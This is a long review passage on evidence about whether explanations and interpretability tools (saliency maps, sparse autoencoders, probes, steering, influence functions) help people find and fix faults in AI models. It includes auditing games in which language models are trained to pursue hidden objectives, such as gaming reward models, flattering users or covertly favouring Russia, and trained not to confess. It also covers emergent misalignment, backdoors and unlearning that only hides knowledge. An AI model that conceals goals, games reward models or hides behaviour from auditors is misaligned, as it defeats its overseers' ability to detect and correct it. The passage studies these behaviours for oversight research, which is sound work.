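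Haag measured only accuracy, so explanations could still save time or help people judge how far to trust a system. He also left out studies in which people predicted the model's output, and studies that showed the explanation only after the task, as a lesson for the next one. His result therefore doesn't measure how well explanations teach.

### Why the findings on explanations seem to conflict

The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations did not significantly affect augmentation or synergy, and it advised researchers to focus less on explanations. Haag found a small gain. *AutoAnalysis* links explanations to greater augmentation (p = 0.002). These results can all be true because they come from different comparisons.

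Haag's figure of 0.09 comes from comparing people in the same study who did the same task with the same AI, with or without an explanation. If the researchers assigned people at random, other differences should even out. The other two results come from moderator analyses, which compare effect sizes between studies with explanations and studies without them. No one assigned explanations to studies at random, so these studies can differ in many other ways.

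Suppose one study tests an AI that is right 90% of the time and explains its answers, and participants' accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. Another study tests an AI that is right 65% of the time and explains nothing, and participants' accuracy rises from 60% to 63%. A moderator analysis would associate explanations with an extra 17 points of improvement. But if half the participants in the first study had received the AI's advice without explanations, they might have reached 79%, which would mean the explanations added only one point.

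This worry is realistic, since *AutoAnalysis* also found that people gain more when the AI is the stronger party. Vaccaro and colleagues call their moderator results exploratory, did not correct for the number of moderators they tested, and say the results don't establish causes. The AI agents may also have made errors that went unnoticed, because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Likewise, the 2024 moderator analysis found no link, but this can't show that explanations are useless, because the studies that used them may have set harder tasks. Haag's comparison is better evidence that the gain is usually small.

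The link in *AutoAnalysis* could still reflect a real benefit, because a chatbot can explain itself in words, which may help people more than coloured pixels do. But the explanations may instead just persuade people to accept the AI's answers, which would increase augmentation whenever the AI is more accurate than they are. If explanations had persuaded everyone in the hotel experiment to copy the AI, augmentation would have risen from 14 to 18 points without anyone getting better at recognising its mistakes.

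To find out whether explanations help people recognise mistakes, researchers have to look separately at cases where the AI is wrong.

### A visible formula and an overpriced apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a model to help them estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood. Some saw the model's whole formula, which in the simplest version was a fixed amount plus $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about an apartment, but the researchers chose apartments and rounded prices so that both versions gave the same prediction in nearly every case. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers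 presented the model.

In the first experiment, each participant guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the apartment's price. People who saw the two-part formula guessed the model's predictions best, so the explanation passed the test of simulatability, but it did not lead them to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-part version, although everyone would have done better on average by copying its predictions.

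The last two apartments tested whether people would follow the model when it was wrong. One was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it ignored the odd combination. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The other was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who had no model estimated its price better than people who had one, and seeing the formula made the estimates worse still.

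The second experiment repeated the first with prices typical of the whole United States and gave much the same results. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model. When they later revised their estimates, the visible formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, half the participants read a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made participants worse at correcting mistakes, but this effect essentially disappeared among those who read the warning.

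The researchers conclude that the numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself. They also considered whether people who had just guessed the model's inflated price were anchored to it. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the harm persisted in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step.

An unfaithful explanation can't be to blame either, since the formula people were shown was the model itself. They understood it and still overlooked the mistake. But the researchers saw from the same formula that the model gave a large value to every extra bathroom, so they knew what kind of apartment to invent to make it fail. The formula therefore helped people who were looking for faults in advance but hindered people who were using the model to price apartments. Developers are usually looking for faults, while doctors are usually using a model to make a decision.

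### Heatmaps from a biased diagnostic model

The apartment experiments tested laypeople on a familiar kind of task. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

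The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed six with an AI model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see a saliency heatmap of the X-ray alongside the predictions.

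| Change in accuracy from 73.0% | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard ones improved it. The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may help somewhat. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. US regulatory guidance recommends explanations partly to protect against such errors.

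Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that some heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood this could have worked out that the model was responding to age. But a heatmap shows only where a model found something, and a busy doctor who sees bright colours over a bone may not realise that the model has inferred the patient's age and is predicting pneumonia because of it. Jabbour told them that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A plain sentence such as "the model predicts pneumonia because this patient is over 80" might work better, but the experiment tested only images.

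### Explanations combined with feedback

The clinicians saw only three patients with biased predictions, so they had little chance to learn what a suspicious heatmap looks like. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is a general weakness of the research. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 had any condition with such feedback.

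Average synergy was 0.3 when people received both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 when they received explanations without feedback. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience how reliable the AI is. For instance, a doctor who later learns the correct diagnoses could notice that predictions based on bones tend to be wrong. Without that feedback, she can judge a prediction only by whether the heatmap looks sensible to her.

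This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The figure of 0.3 is based on 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. It is also another comparison across studies, since none of the 74 studies randomly assigned some participants to get feedback and others to get none. The direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers accounted for other features of the studies, one at a time, but they still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

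Most studies also report only an average over all cases, which hides any improvement between the first case and the last. Berger and colleagues could follow people case by case in three studies. They found that participants learned to side with a more accurate AI only when the study gave them informative signals. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero had such signals for every practice puzzle.

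People who oversee AI systems may not get such feedback. A pharmacist can sometimes find out within days that a chatbot's advice was wrong, but someone who checks a model's long research report, or looks for signs of deception, may never find out whether their judgment was right. Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder, so their most hopeful finding applies least to the hardest cases of oversight.

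### When people check a more capable AI

Scalable oversight is research on how people can check AI systems that know more than they do. Its participants are prone to automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right.

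In the first of two experiments, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions and could discuss them with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall. In the second experiment, people searched online to check the model's long answers. They became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

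Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more optimistic experiment from 2022, in which people who talked to a language model did better than people alone or the model alone. This synergy may not have required any skill at checking the model. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly.

People could have gained much of the benefit by answering the questions they were sure of and copying the model on the rest. Suppose the model is right on 75 of 100 questions and a person knows the answers to 20, including 5 that the model gets wrong. With this strategy the pair scores 80, without the person judging any of the model's arguments. As models learn more, people will know fewer answers that the models don't, and the advantage will shrink. Synergy therefore does not establish that people can oversee a model unless the experiment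 also shows how they achieved it.

#### Auditors who accept an assistant's judgement

In the 2026 study *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, by Park, Barreto and colleagues, 71 students from a single university course searched for failures in a shopping chatbot. Most had never tried to make a chatbot misbehave. Each student spent 12 minutes working without help and 12 minutes with three AI assistants, in varying order. One assistant suggested messages to send, another read the conversation and named any failure, and a third drafted the report. The assistants worked from text and had no access to the chatbot's activations.

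With the assistants, the auditors' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% of attempts, and they tried a wider range of strategies. Of the 71 auditors, 35 found nothing with or without the assistants. Several auditors said the suggestions gave them ideas when they had none, while others noticed that their own messages began to resemble the suggested ones.

The auditors left the assistants' judgements largely unchanged. The assistant that looked for failures flagged 275 of 310 turns in the conversations. On these turns, the auditors agreed with its category of failure 96% of the time and its severity rating 81% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changing a word. One auditor said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

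High agreement isn't necessarily overreliance, since the assistant may often have been right. Some auditors credited it with finding safety problems they would have missed, while others complained that it flagged harmless replies. No independent expert judged the conversations, so it is unclear who was right. The success rate is uncertain for the same reason, because it depends on the auditors' own verdicts. Some of the increase may have come from better attacks, and some from auditors becoming more willing to call a reply a failure. Still, the auditors did not defer completely, since they counted only 51 of the 310 assisted attempts as successful, far fewer than the assistant's flags would suggest.

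Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people material to think about from help that does part of the thinking for them. Auditors could reject, edit or build on a suggested message, and 38 of the 71 wrote at least some of their own. A finished verdict or report mainly prompts people to approve it. The same concern applies to white-box tools. Auditors can interpret an SAE feature themselves if they see the texts that activate it most strongly, but the label "deception" alone gives them only a conclusion.

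### From feature attributions to language models

Little of this evidence involves the tools that mechanistic researchers now build. Haag's studies mostly test feature attributions for classifiers, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave laypeople a single linear formula. The generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* is closer to those tools, but a chatbot's written explanation doesn't come from an analysis of its activations. Haag's 0.09 therefore doesn't estimate how much an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder would help.

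The findings about people should carry over to mechanistic tools better than the numbers, because distraction, deference and the search for confirming evidence don't depend on how researchers produced the explanation. If eight coefficients can overwhelm someone pricing an apartment, a graph with hundreds of features could easily do the same. Mechanistic tools also add the risk of an unfaithful explanation. The apartment formula was perfectly faithful, but a feature label may be wrong and a natural-language autoencoder may invent details, so an overseer would have to catch the explanation's mistakes as well as the model's.

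Some differences favour the newer tools. A description in words can state a reason that a heatmap leaves the viewer to guess. Investigators can also test an explanation by steering the model and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted, while the clinicians could only look at the picture. The task is often different too. In most experiments a person decides whether to accept one answer, but a developer may have weeks to search for an unknown fault and can confirm it by other means before acting. The researchers who used the apartment formula to invent a misleading apartment had a task much closer to the developer's.

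Experiments with mechanistic explanations should therefore still compare explanations with advice alone, and include cases in which the model is wrong. They could also give some participants a placebo, such as an equally fluent explanation taken from a different input. If people became just as confident and accurate with the placebo, the content of the real explanation would not have helped them. Experiments could also ask participants for their own judgement first, which is easy to do and removed the harm in the apartment experiments.

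## Comparisons with simpler methods for finding and fixing faults

Developers looking for a fault have simpler alternatives to interpretability. They can read a model's replies, reword its prompt or collect better training data without knowing anything about its activations.

Debugging has four steps, and a tool that helps with one may be useless for the next. In the case of the hospital chatbot that gives wrong advice about warfarin, they look like this:

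| Step | What a developer can do from outside | What internals could add |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Ask many questions and check the answers | A warning about a fault that no test question has triggered |
| Locate its cause | Change one detail of the question at a time | A feature or training example that nobody thought to suspect |
| Repair it | Add an instruction to the prompt, or train on correct answers | A change aimed at the cause when no suitable prompt or data exists |
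| Check for side effects | Rerun tests of everything else the chatbot does | Signs that the repair only hid the fault |

### Planted faults in image classifiers

A debugging tool is hard to test when nobody knows the right answer, so Julius Adebayo and colleagues broke image classifiers on purpose. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the saliency maps. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change drastically. Maps made from plain gradients did change, but those from a popular variant called Guided Backpropagation barely changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes. A developer could see the outline of a dog in such a map and wrongly conclude that the network had recognised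 the dog.

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld objected in 2021 that the choice of images affects this test, since very different networks may respond to the same prominent object. Passing the test is also only a minimum requirement. Adebayo's group went on in 2020 to plant faults that developers might face. They trained a classifier on pictures in which birds always appeared against the sky and dogs against bamboo, and the saliency maps correctly highlighted the backgrounds. But the maps didn't reliably expose mislabelled training images. People asked to judge whether a classifier was defective relied mostly on its answers, not on the maps.

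A 2022 study by the same group tested whether explanations reveal misleading cues that a classifier had learned to rely on, including a blurred background. The explanations could sometimes confirm a cue the investigator already suspected, but they were ineffective when the investigator didn't know what to look for, especially with the blur, which is hard to see. Some saliency maps also suggested that a classifier relied on a planted cue when it didn't.

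Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations.

### Steering compared with prompts and fine-tuning

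Steering could help with the repair step. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared it with simpler ways of changing what a model writes, using two layers in each of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 500 concepts for each layer. For methods that need training, a language model wrote 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

The models then had to follow ordinary instructions while each method pushed them to bring in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model graded each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

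score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a method gains nothing by making the model write about the bridge and ignore the question. The researchers also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, using AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
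|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Steering vector from averaged activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

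Prompting was the best way to steer. Even counting words detected concepts better than SAE features chosen by label, though it may have benefited from verbal habits of the language model that wrote the examples. The probe's directions were among the best for detecting a concept but among the worst for producing it, so a method that helps find a fault may not help fix it. Similarly, Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that knowing which layer of a language model seemed to store a fact didn't help them choose the best layer to edit to change that fact.

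The SAE results partly reflect bad labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users had tagged with topics such as "baseball" when they wrote them. They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and mostly inactive elsewhere, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA but still below prompting.

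However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags for which they had found a good feature. A developer starts with a particular fault, and the SAE may have no feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes steering less useful in a product.

Prompting has an advantage in this comparison because developers train chat models to follow prompts. But some faults are failures to follow prompts, and others are hard to fix with an instruction. For example, telling a model to forget that it is being tested might only remind it. Anthropic used steering to suppress this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but even there, according to Google DeepMind, the best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

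### Probes on unfamiliar data

SAEs might still help people notice faults. An ordinary probe uses every number in an activation, so it can learn accidental patterns in its training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to rely on the relevant concepts and so work better on unfamiliar data.

Researchers trained probes to detect harmful requests using 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts contained new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a forbidden request. Others, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters, only looked harmful.

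The ordinary probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes with about 20 SAE features did almost as well on familiar data but clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also lost relevant information, since an ordinary probe scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts when it read their reconstructions instead of the original activations. The researchers couldn't tell whether their SAEs were poor or whether "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of the model's own concepts.

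Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. They imagined a practitioner who tries five standard methods and uses whichever does best on a validation set, then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the results. With plenty of data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAE probes gave no overall advantage with little data, unbalanced data or wrong labels either. One SAE feature scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase "living room" in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French.

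When SAE probes could read every token of a text instead of only the last one, their share of wins over ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the researchers let the ordinary probes read every token too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers' commentary, says they repeatedly saw improvements like this disappear once they had found a strong baseline.

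In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs. Smith and colleagues write that their own probing results would not have been enough to justify this, but other groups had found similar problems with probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They had also seen few convincing successes, and most of those involved simple concepts. In one, SAEs beat the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The team kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained failures.

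#### Single neurons as a cheaper tool

SAEs became popular partly because single neurons respond to unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reconsider this by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's computation. For example, one neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

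*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. An AI agent or a simple search picks neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without further training. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods did.

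Neurons could be useful to a developer who can name a fault but has no labelled examples of it. This advantage is small when a language model can write the examples, which cost less than a cent per concept in AxBench, and larger when the fault is hard to imitate convincingly.

### Discovering a cause and acting on a known one

Google DeepMind values SAEs for finding unexpected things, but thinks researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it. This fits the results so far. AxBench gave every method the name of a concept, and the probing studies supplied labelled examples, so neither tested the main advantage of an SAE, which is that it works without a predefined target. The distinction between known and unknown targets is harder to apply to cases where interpretability did seem to help.

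#### Faults in datasets

Smith and colleagues found one such case in their own data. Among the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe trained on this data could have learned to treat questions as safe. The team fixed the data before comparing the probes. This also helped the ordinary probe, so the comparison understates what the SAE contributed.

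Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation often distinguished the two, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. In CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a feature for bad grammar often correctly contradicted the labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels.

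The researchers could also have found both faults with ordinary probes. When they ran one on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it reacted most strongly to punctuation. Another probe's disagreements with the CoLA labels exposed mistakes. The SAE was mainly more convenient, because its features already had labels and different features could point to different problems. Smith and colleagues, who had used the SAE first, doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with probes alone.

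In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell nurses from professors using biographies in which every nurse was a woman and every professor a man, so it learned to rely on gender. A person then read the labels of the SAE features the classifier used and removed those related to gender. After some retraining, its accuracy on balanced data rose from about 62% to 93%. A classifier trained on balanced data from the start was equally accurate, but the SAE method didn't require such data.

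#### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. To their surprise, the model also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

OpenAI's Miles Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing SAE features before and after fine-tuning, and found a "toxic persona" feature that is normally active in text about morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned model behave better. This suggests that the model had learned to act like a bad character in general, not just to write bad code. In one experiment, the feature was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the behavioural test found no misalignment at that level.

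Experiments on the training data had already suggested a similar cause. Betley and colleagues trained another model on insecure code that users had requested for a security class, and it did not become broadly misaligned. This showed that the apparent intention behind the code mattered, and they did not have to look inside the model to find that out. Wang and colleagues largely realigned a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on only a few hundred good examples. Interpretability identified a more specific cause and possibly gave an earlier warning, but ordinary fine-tuning was enough to fix the model.

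Experiments with deliberately hidden behaviours test discovery more directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents with a natural-language autoencoder outperformed baselines on one such benchmark.

#### Changing what a model learns

A developer who knows the cause of a fault can also use the model's internals during training, for example by removing the directions for an unwanted concept from the activations. Helena Casademunt and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method, called concept ablation fine-tuning, reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without changing the training data or making the model worse at the task it was learning.

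In preventative steering, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added a vector for a trait such as "evil" during training and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards evil answers, training should change the weights less in that direction.

A prompt can do something similar. Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on data that included an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then left the instruction out after training. This method, which they call inoculation prompting, also reduced emergent misalignment. It is much easier to use than a vector, at least when the developer can describe the fault in a sentence.

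Google DeepMind calls better data an "extremely strong baseline" for all such methods. It also says that developers would have to change their training software considerably to use the methods, and that the methods will fail under enough training pressure. It thinks they are most promising for problems that better data can't easily fix, such as a model that behaves well only in training. So even when developers know the cause of a fault, a model's internals can be worth using if developers can't produce the data needed to fix it.

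#### Finding harmful training examples

Better data isn't always a rival to interpretability, because a tool can also show developers which data to improve. Influence functions estimate how a model's error on one input would change if a particular example had not been in the training data. They need the model's weights but don't explain what its neurons or features represent. The estimate is

change in error ≈ (1/n) gₜ · H⁻¹ · gₓ

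Here n is the number of training examples, gₜ is the gradient of the error on the input in question, and gₓ is the gradient of the error on the training example. These gradients measure how each error would change if the weights changed slightly. H is a table of how the gradients of the training error change as the weights change.

Suppose a model has one weight, which is its estimate for every delivery time. Its training data contains four deliveries of 10 minutes and a fifth mistyped as 60. If the error is half the squared difference, the best estimate is the average, 20 minutes, and H is 1. For a new delivery of 10 minutes, gₜ is 20 − 10 = 10. For the mistyped record, gₓ is 20 − 60 = −40. The formula predicts that removing this record changes the error on the new delivery by 10 × (−40) / 5 = −80. The true change is −50, because the error falls from 50 to zero. If a correct record is removed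 instead, the formula predicts an increase of 20, and the true increase is about 28. The predicted amounts are rough, but the formula correctly identifies the mistyped record as the harmful one.

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang introduced influence functions to deep learning in 2017. In one test they flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset, and checking the most influential emails first found the wrong labels faster than starting with the emails that had the largest errors. Orgad and colleagues cite a more recent success in robotics, where Agia and colleagues used the method to identify harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

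Influence functions are harder to apply to large language models because the Hessian, H, is far too big to compute exactly. In 2024, Zhe Li and colleagues found that influence functions did poorly on most of their tests with these models, and that simply looking for training examples with similar activations worked better.

Chen and colleagues compared two ways of finding training examples that strengthen an unwanted trait in a model. One measured how far each example would push the model along the internal direction for that trait. The other was a black-box method in which a language model checked the data. The first method found some examples that strengthened the trait but that the language model had not flagged. The researchers already knew which trait they were worried about, but not which examples caused it.

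### Checking whether a repair worked

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye et al., 2026) tested whether steering could switch off backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A steering direction built from six general questions worked no better than random directions. One built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. The paper also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so developers need to read some of those answers too.

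A repair can also seem to work while the fault remains. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and usually test these methods by asking the model questions about that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of publicly available models that had undergone unlearning, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

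Simpler checks can also expose unlearning methods that hide knowledge instead of removing it. In 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues took a model that had undergone a leading unlearning method and restored most of the dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning it on ten unrelated examples. A developer who only wants to know whether the knowledge is gone could use that test. A developer designing a method that does remove it would also want to know how current methods hide it, and examining the neurons is more informative about that.

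## Experiments that test whether the tools help an investigator

Most comparisons between interpretability and simpler methods start with a known fault. But an investigator examining a new model doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. If she concludes that it secretly favours one country in political discussions, nobody knows the right answer to check her conclusion against, so it is hard to tell whether her tools helped or misled her.

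In an auditing game, researchers train a model to behave in some undesirable way and to hide it, and investigators who don't know what the behaviour is try to find it. Because the organisers know what they planted, they can mark each report right or wrong and measure how much a tool helps. Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a "model organism", after species such as mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of others.

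### The first blind game

Samuel Marks and colleagues published the first game of this kind in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. To plant the objective, they first trained a language model on invented documents about the odd preferences of reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. One such preference was for adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to act on some of these preferences. It also began to satisfy others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models, whether or not users liked the result. Further training taught it not to admit this aim.

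Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth had neither, so the result doesn't show that white-box methods made the difference. The training data included the invented documents, and anyone who searched it for the right word could read about the objective in plain English. An SAE feature might suggest that word, but so might something odd in the model's output, such as a strange recipe. To separate the two advantages, the organisers would have needed a team with the data but not the weights, and another with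 the weights but not the data. Real training data is also unlikely to contain thousands of documents that describe the model's fault.

Later work on the same model separates the advantages somewhat better. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents and report that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also benchmarked agents on this model and found that those with natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) beat the baselines. These agents could succeed without the training data, and the researchers had not used that data to train the NLA either. Their result is therefore better evidence than the earlier study that access to the model's internals helped, although it concerns one model with one planted objective.

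### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the game on a much larger scale. In February they released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, defending the dignity of inanimate objects, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned it from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which an AI model had shown it. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, but a model that was hiding something might not. The researchers therefore trained them not to confess, either by having them imitate replies with the confession edited out or by also penalising the original confessions. Adding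 the penalty worked better. Combining the two ways of planting with the two ways of discouraging confessions gave four versions of each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 models in total.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each model.

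The most successful tools were black-box ones that use a language model in unusual ways. With text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a user. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message. With prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the target's reply and the target continues from there. In the "scaffolded" version of each tool, another model writes up to 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results.

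| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with prompts the agent wrote | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, the logit lens (which translates activations in a middle layer into the words the model would predict from them), and two kinds of steering. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had made the target:

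| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of the white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Almost none (about 34% with or without them) |
| Documents | Penalties | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Penalties | Success fell by 3.8 points |

The tools averaged in the top row differed widely in how much they helped. On those models, the agent did 11 points worse with steering towards honesty than with ordinary chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and steering with a vector built from prefilled confessions did best. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of target.

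Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the same models, far above any of these averages. But a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well write another when asked to continue a text, so this result also depends a lot on how the researchers planted the behaviour. On the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool added more than 2.1 points to ordinary chat, and 9 of the 12 tools made the agent worse. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools beat the white-box ones overall, but neither kind helped the agent much on the models that hid their behaviour best.

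Results for individual models can differ from the averages. One model expresses scepticism whenever someone mentions specific legislation on AI. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles led to the right answer in 14 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion in 15 each, so comparing the SAE only with ordinary chat would overstate its value.

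Another model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent discover this, but scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, helped in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies.

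### The gap between finding evidence and using it

Before running the full investigations, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence. They either showed the output to a language model and asked it to guess the behaviour, or asked a grader with access to the answer whether the output pointed towards it. Some tools passed these tests but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

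One problem is that agents don't use the tools enough, or use them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could prefill the target's response, it often wrote an opening that the target would probably have chosen anyway, so the target gave its usual answer. This explains why scaffolding helped so much with tools that were otherwise useless.

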